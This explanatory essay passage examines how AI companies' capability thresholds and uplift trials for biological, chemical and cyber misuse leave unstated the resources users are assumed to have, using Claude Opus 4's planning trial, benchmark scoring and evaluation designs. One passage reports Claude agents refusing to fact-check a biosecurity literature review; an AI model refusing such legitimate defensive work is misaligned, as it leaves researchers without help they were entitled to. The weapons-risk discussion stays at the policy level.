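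More recent evidence is also mixed. Stewart reports that models could not yet automate AI research in a new test from Epoch AI. But Bogaart and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend on Epoch AI's general index, even though yearly growth in new computing capacity had slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024. They caution that the score is a single data point and could reflect AI systems helping with research, better human ideas or a larger share of the available chips.

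## Whether capability evaluations should specify the complements

Laboratories, payment systems, software tools and computing power all affect what someone can do with an AI model, and they can change while the model stays the same. Companies nevertheless rely mainly on tests of a new model to decide how strictly to protect it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published a policy for making this decision. These policies set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm and so needs stronger protection.

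### What the thresholds assume about users

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it. The policy does not state whether these people have a laboratory, money or a willing supplier.

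The higher threshold is more specific, covering new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 and a team with, for example, millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. A model crosses it if its help would let the team complete the whole process without the specialist they would otherwise have to recruit, one of a few hundred world leaders in the field. Anthropic considers scarce expertise the main barrier at present. If the main barrier were instead a material, a model could supply all the expertise and still not cross the threshold until the material became easier to buy.

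OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also covers biology and chemistry, along with computer security and AI systems that improve themselves. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, quotes the conditions for the level OpenAI calls High. In biology and chemistry, the user is a novice with a basic relevant background, and OpenAI measures the model's help against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. In computer security, one way to meet the condition is to automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", which is an assumption about the defender, but the condition does not describe the attacker.

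Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises two other approaches. Google DeepMind describes how a system could cause severe harm, either alone or by helping someone. Meta starts from threat scenarios and considers whether a model uniquely enables one of them. Meta stops development if the model does, and does not release the model if it only gives significant help.

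The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies which risks companies should assess but lets them define their own risk levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which draws partly on European Commission guidance, describes the cyber risk as enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for example by lowering barriers for malicious actors. A company framework hosted by METR (2025) covers cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and defines the levels for each by what the model can do.

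| Framework and field | What crosses the threshold | Actor | Resources or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to make or obtain one and use it | People with a basic technical background | None stated |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | Replacing scarce expertise | A well-resourced team | Millions of dollars and recent PhDs, compared with the best AI models of 2023 |
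| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Meaningful help to create a known threat | A novice with a basic relevant background | Compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, computer security, High | Removing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks | None stated | Reasonably hardened targets, for one of the two ways to qualify |
| Google DeepMind, misuse | Help that leads to severe harm | Differs by threshold | Differs by threshold |
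| Meta, misuse | Uniquely enabling a threat scenario | Set by the scenario | Set by the scenario |
| EU Code of Practice | Each company defines its own levels | Malicious actors in general | Left to each company |

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for computer attacks. Anthropic lists its levels for these attacks in a separate document, which it published to comply with a California law.

The years in the last column matter because a trial usually compares a model with today's internet, as Active Site's did. Suppose that 4% of beginners could complete a task with the tools of 2021, 6% can do it with today's internet and 12% can do it with a new model. The model triples the success rate by OpenAI's definition, which uses the 2021 baseline, but doubles it in the trial. A company that compared the trial's result directly with its threshold would underestimate the uplift.

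Companies also change the actor that their thresholds describe. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By July 2026 its higher threshold described a well-funded team instead. Anthropic (2026) said that a revision in May better matched the threat that concerned it. The new description may well be better, but one model's distance from the old threshold cannot be compared with another model's distance from the new one.

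### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company had to strengthen its protections if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one.

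The most relevant evidence came from a planning trial in Anthropic's safety report on the model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, and the one with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%.

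Anthropic's analysis suggested that an uplift of at least 5 would create significant additional risk, and that one of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below both limits, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for stricter protection. That was reasonable with groups this small. If the internet group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have produced an uplift of 3.15, which is above the lower limit.

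No model could have reached the upper limit of 5 in this trial, because the internet group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4. Anthropic had an alternative limit based on raw scores, but the example shows why an evaluator needs to check how well people do without a model before setting a limit on the ratio.

Other tests gave mixed results. On one long virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.8 that Anthropic treated as evidence of dangerous ability. On another it scored 0.72, which was too low to count as such evidence but too high to be reassuring. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below Anthropic's limit of 27. In the planning trial, every participant made at least one critical error.

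The safety report was unusually clear that the planning trial left out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence, and it called written trials much weaker stand-ins for real situations. Anthropic could have used these omissions to justify a higher limit, but it kept a similar one to be cautious. Another of its tests did include a complement, because a design had to be workable and also get past DNA suppliers' checks, and no model met both requirements.

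Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two further reasons for acting early. The company wanted the protections ready before a model required them, and it expected to improve them through use. The main new protection was a set of AI filters that block a narrow range of harmful information in conversations. Such filters sometimes block legitimate work, but Anthropic could remove them if it later found that the model did not need them.

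Protections on a model can also have gaps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not cover contractors' conversations until April 2026.

Companies have since used similar reasoning about other models. In August 2026, according to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic was treating its models as having crossed the lower chemical and biological threshold but not the higher one. That same month, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model.

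Requiring a company to show that a model is safe before removing protections is sensible when the evidence is weak and the company can reverse its decision. But this rule doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. For Opus 4, Anthropic might have needed to know whether beginners could carry out the plans, whether they could get the materials, or both. A list of which complements a test supplied and which it omitted would at least identify the missing evidence.

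### One model on both sides of a limit

Stating these *resource assumptions* would also make results easier to compare. In the three-step task from the beginning, a model raises the chance of success at the first step to 0.5, the chance at the second step is also 0.5, and the chance at the last step depends on a complement. Suppose a government decides that no model may give its users more than a 1% chance of completing the whole task.

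| Situation outside the model | Chance at the last step | Chance of the whole task with the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last step is hard | 0.01 | 0.25% | Under the limit |
| A commercial service offers another way to do the hard step | About 0.21 | About 5.2% | Over |
| The last step is easier | 0.2 | 5% | Over |
| Supplier checks make the easier step harder | 0.03 | 0.75% | Under |

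The model and its test score are the same in every row. Two evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, if one assumed a hard last step and the other an easier one. A new service could also put an approved model over the limit, and better supplier checks could bring a forbidden one back under it. A one-percentage-point limit on the increase the model causes would give the same four results.

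Readers often cannot tell whether two companies' results differ because of the models or the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have promised to track how much their models help people do harm, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that the companies use different tasks, grading criteria and ways of reporting. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* adds that the methods are often too opaque for outsiders to know what an evaluation measures.

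### When a score passes for a risk estimate

Readers can also mistake a number reported without its assumptions for an estimate of risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. This literature review by Turner, who has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years, draws on hundreds of papers about benchmarks, uplift trials, DNA screening and company policies.

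A benchmark score is limited evidence of real harm, partly because a benchmark leaves out the rest of the task. Sienicki and Sienicki write that evidence for one step "does not automatically support the entire pathway". Anthropic similarly says of its own tests that a quiz score is not enough and that evaluators need to observe people in situations close to the threat.

Many benchmarks also no longer distinguish between models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study, examined what the scores can still reveal about new abilities. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of whoever answers it. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer is

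P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose an old model has an ability of 3 and a new one has an ability of 4. On questions with a difficulty of 0, the old model would be right 95% of the time and the new one 98%. On questions with a difficulty of 3.5, those figures would be 38% and 62%. If most questions are easy, the average score hardly changes, even though the new model is much better at the hard ones.

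Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks had stopped being informative, but some still separated the models. Recent improvements were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, bear on real-world risk, so the average score can stay flat despite a worrying improvement. But it would also be wrong to treat a jump in scores on the difficult tasks as a jump in danger, because the connection between those tasks and harm is still theoretical and depends partly on what the user has besides the model.

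Epoch AI found that model scores had quickly approached the maximum on every benchmark with a clear public description, including those designed to measure practical laboratory skill. Either models have learned much of what matters in a laboratory or, as the laboratory trials suggest, written questions leave out much of it.

### The case against discounting, and the replies

Many researchers who accept all this still object to *discounting*, which means lowering an estimate of danger because the user lacks something. Brent and McKelvey, for example, warn about false security. If a company wrongly treats tacit knowledge as a barrier, it will release a model with too little protection.

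Complements can also change after a model's release. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, says that agents may increasingly coordinate specialised biological software throughout a project, from planning to laboratory automation. A model that is harmless without such tools might become dangerous once someone connects it to them. In Booz Allen's tests of computer attacks, an attack harness had a similar effect on a weaker model.

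A company that runs a model on its own servers could state what would make its evaluation result stop holding. For example, it could report that its conclusion holds only while no commercial laboratory accepts a certain kind of work from customers it has not screened. If that changed, the company could test again and strengthen its filters. Such a result would be more useful than an unconditional one because officials would know which changes to watch for.

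This reply fails for open-weight models. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks from releasing a model's weights as irreversible. It recommends testing for the worst misuse before release, including what someone could achieve by deliberately retraining the model. By the same reasoning, a developer should assume that users will have the best laboratories, tools and services they are likely to have at any time while the model is still useful to them.

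That period need not be very long. If better open models appear within a year, the old one adds little risk unless the newer ones have stronger protection. An evaluator could therefore assume only the complements expected over the next few years. But forecasts of AI progress have been wrong by years, which is a reason to leave a generous margin.

A further objection is that evaluators cannot see what resources attackers have. The users in Anthropic's five suspected cases concealed their locations, and secret programmes do not disclose their equipment, so an evaluator who assumes a poorly equipped attacker may be guessing.

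An evaluator can avoid some of this guessing by reporting the point where the conclusion would change. In the example with a 1% limit, that point is a 0.04 chance at the last step, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.01. The evaluator does not have to decide whether the true chance is 0.01 or 0.03, since the model is under the limit either way. An intelligence agency or DNA supplier may know whether anyone is likely to have a chance above 0.04, even if the AI company does not. If nobody knows, the company should not rely on the last step to keep people safe.

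Companies also have a financial reason to choose convenient assumptions. A company that wanted to release a model could assume that its users had no laboratory, no training and little patience, and then report a low risk without falsifying anything. Leaving the assumptions unstated does not prevent this, because every test assumes something about what people have, whereas stating them would let critics find the convenient ones.

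Disclosure works better if someone other than the company sets the assumptions, or if the company sets them before seeing the results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes run a secure register where researchers would submit their methods for independent review before collecting data. They also want researchers who claim a model is safe to test whether its uplift is below a limit set in advance. A small trial that finds no significant difference would not meet that standard.

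Anthropic's current policy provides another place for such checks. It requires risk reports that specify the threats the company considered, the evidence on each model and other factors that affected the analysis. It also requires a full outside review when a report both covers a model that can automate much of AI research and omits information a reviewer would consider important. The company's trustees can request a review at other times. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they comment publicly on its reasoning. These reports could include a statement of resource assumptions without a new procedure.

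The hardest objection to answer may be that publishing an evaluation's assumptions could help attackers. Anthropic kept the details of its priority threats private for this reason when it released Opus 4. If a report named the exact missing material, an attacker would know what to look for. But evaluators can state publicly, as Active Site did, that a test provided an equipped laboratory and materials but no expert help, without describing a route to a weapon. Reviewers with suitable clearance could see the withheld details.

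The objections are mainly reasons not to lower the estimated risk too much when complements are missing, and much weaker reasons not to report which ones the test supplied. For example, Anthropic acknowledged that its Opus 4 trial omitted materials and practical skill, but still kept its cautious limit.

### Four ways to design an evaluation

An evaluator could assume that users have every complement, describe one set of complements, report results for several sets, or repeat the assessment when a complement changes. These approaches differ in cost and in the mistakes they are likely to cause.

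| Design | Main advantage | Main drawback | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume every complement | Does not depend on barriers that may disappear | Classes too many models as dangerous | Open-weight releases and early warnings |
| State one set | Cheap, clear and easy to repeat | Can miss the most dangerous users | A threat that officials already understand well |
| Report several sets | Shows who gains most from the model | Costs more and needs different participants | Major decisions about leading models |
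| Retest when a complement changes | Keeps an old conclusion up to date | Somebody has to notice the change and act | Models that a company can still restrict |

*Assuming every complement* is the simplest rule. In the three-step example, it means setting the chances of success at the last two steps to 1, so the model's users succeed 50% of the time, far over the 1% limit. But people without the model would succeed 10% of the time, which is also over the limit, and many ordinary tools would fail the same test. The rule can warn of possible danger, but it is less useful for choosing between protections because it leaves out DNA screening and every other defence outside the model.

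Too much caution also hinders people working on defence. Turner asked a group of Claude agents to check the facts in his review, but nearly every model he tried refused at some point because the text discusses ways that people might evade safeguards. He eventually finished checking them by hand.

*Stating one set* resembles what most laboratory trials already do. Active Site's result applies to beginners with a stocked laboratory and eight weeks, and readers who know these conditions can judge how far it extends. The risk is that evaluators will use the same set for every question. A company could repeat the beginners' trial for each new model and never learn how much its models help trained scientists, who may be the first to benefit.

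*Reporting several sets* of complements would make that harder to overlook. The following figures are invented. The model helps each kind of user with only the first step, but the users start with different skills and resources.

| User | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained person | 0.05% | 0.25% | 5 | 0.2 points |
| Trained person with a laboratory | 6.4% | 9.6% | 1.5 | 3.2 points |
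| Organised group | 40.5% | 42.75% | 1.06 | 2.25 points |

The untrained person has by far the largest ratio and the smallest increase. A limit on the ratio would therefore restrict the model because of untrained people, while a limit of one percentage point on the increase would restrict it because of the other two kinds of user. The organised group would exceed a 1% limit on the total chance even without AI, so for such users the limit has to apply to the increase. These figures don't account for how many people of each kind might try.

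Existing assessments contain parts of this design. Anthropic's two thresholds describe different users. SecureBio focused on one kind of user when it concluded, in a report on models it had tested before release, that their potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined how Anthropic decided that a later model could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need. The reviewers pointed out that this decision relied heavily on labor-intensive evaluations.

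The main argument against evaluating with several sets of complements is cost. An evaluator can save money by measuring the model's effect on a step once, then recalculating the result under different assumptions about the other steps, as in the tables above. This works only if the model helps different users equally, which it may not, because beginners are more likely to follow bad advice. The evaluator therefore needs to run at least a small trial with each kind of user, but can estimate the availability of materials and services from surveys of suppliers.

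*Retesting when a complement changes* would catch cases where a new service or tool has made an old conclusion wrong. Under current policies, the timing of reassessments depends more on the calendar and on new models. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or identifies a particularly risky internal one. A cheaper laboratory robot does not trigger the separate analysis, although the next regular report could take it into account. In 2025, however, Anthropic said it would watch for changes in the number of potential attackers and the complexity of the steps they would have to complete.

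Many reassessments would not require another trial. If a company knows the model's effect on the first step and learns that a commercial service has raised the chance at the last step from 0.01 to 0.21, it can simply recalculate the total. A new trial is necessary when the change affects how people use the model, such as when an agent that can run experiments replaces a chatbot that only gives advice. Triggers for reassessment could include a new kind of automated laboratory, a widely available attack harness, a change in the law on DNA screening, or a large fall in the cost of running many attempts.

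Changes that reduce risk should count as well. If supplier checks bring a model back under the limit, a company could relax filters that obstruct legitimate research. It should first confirm that the checks work in practice, because many suppliers may go unchecked even if the law requires checks, and relaxing the filters too early is more dangerous than relaxing them too late.

These designs work best together. For a closed model, an evaluator could start with a quick screen that assumes users have every complement. If the model fails, the evaluator could then report results for several sets of complements and list the changes that would require a retest. Evaluators need to test an open-weight model with the most generous plausible set before its release, because the model can't be recalled afterwards, even if a later retest helps warn defenders.
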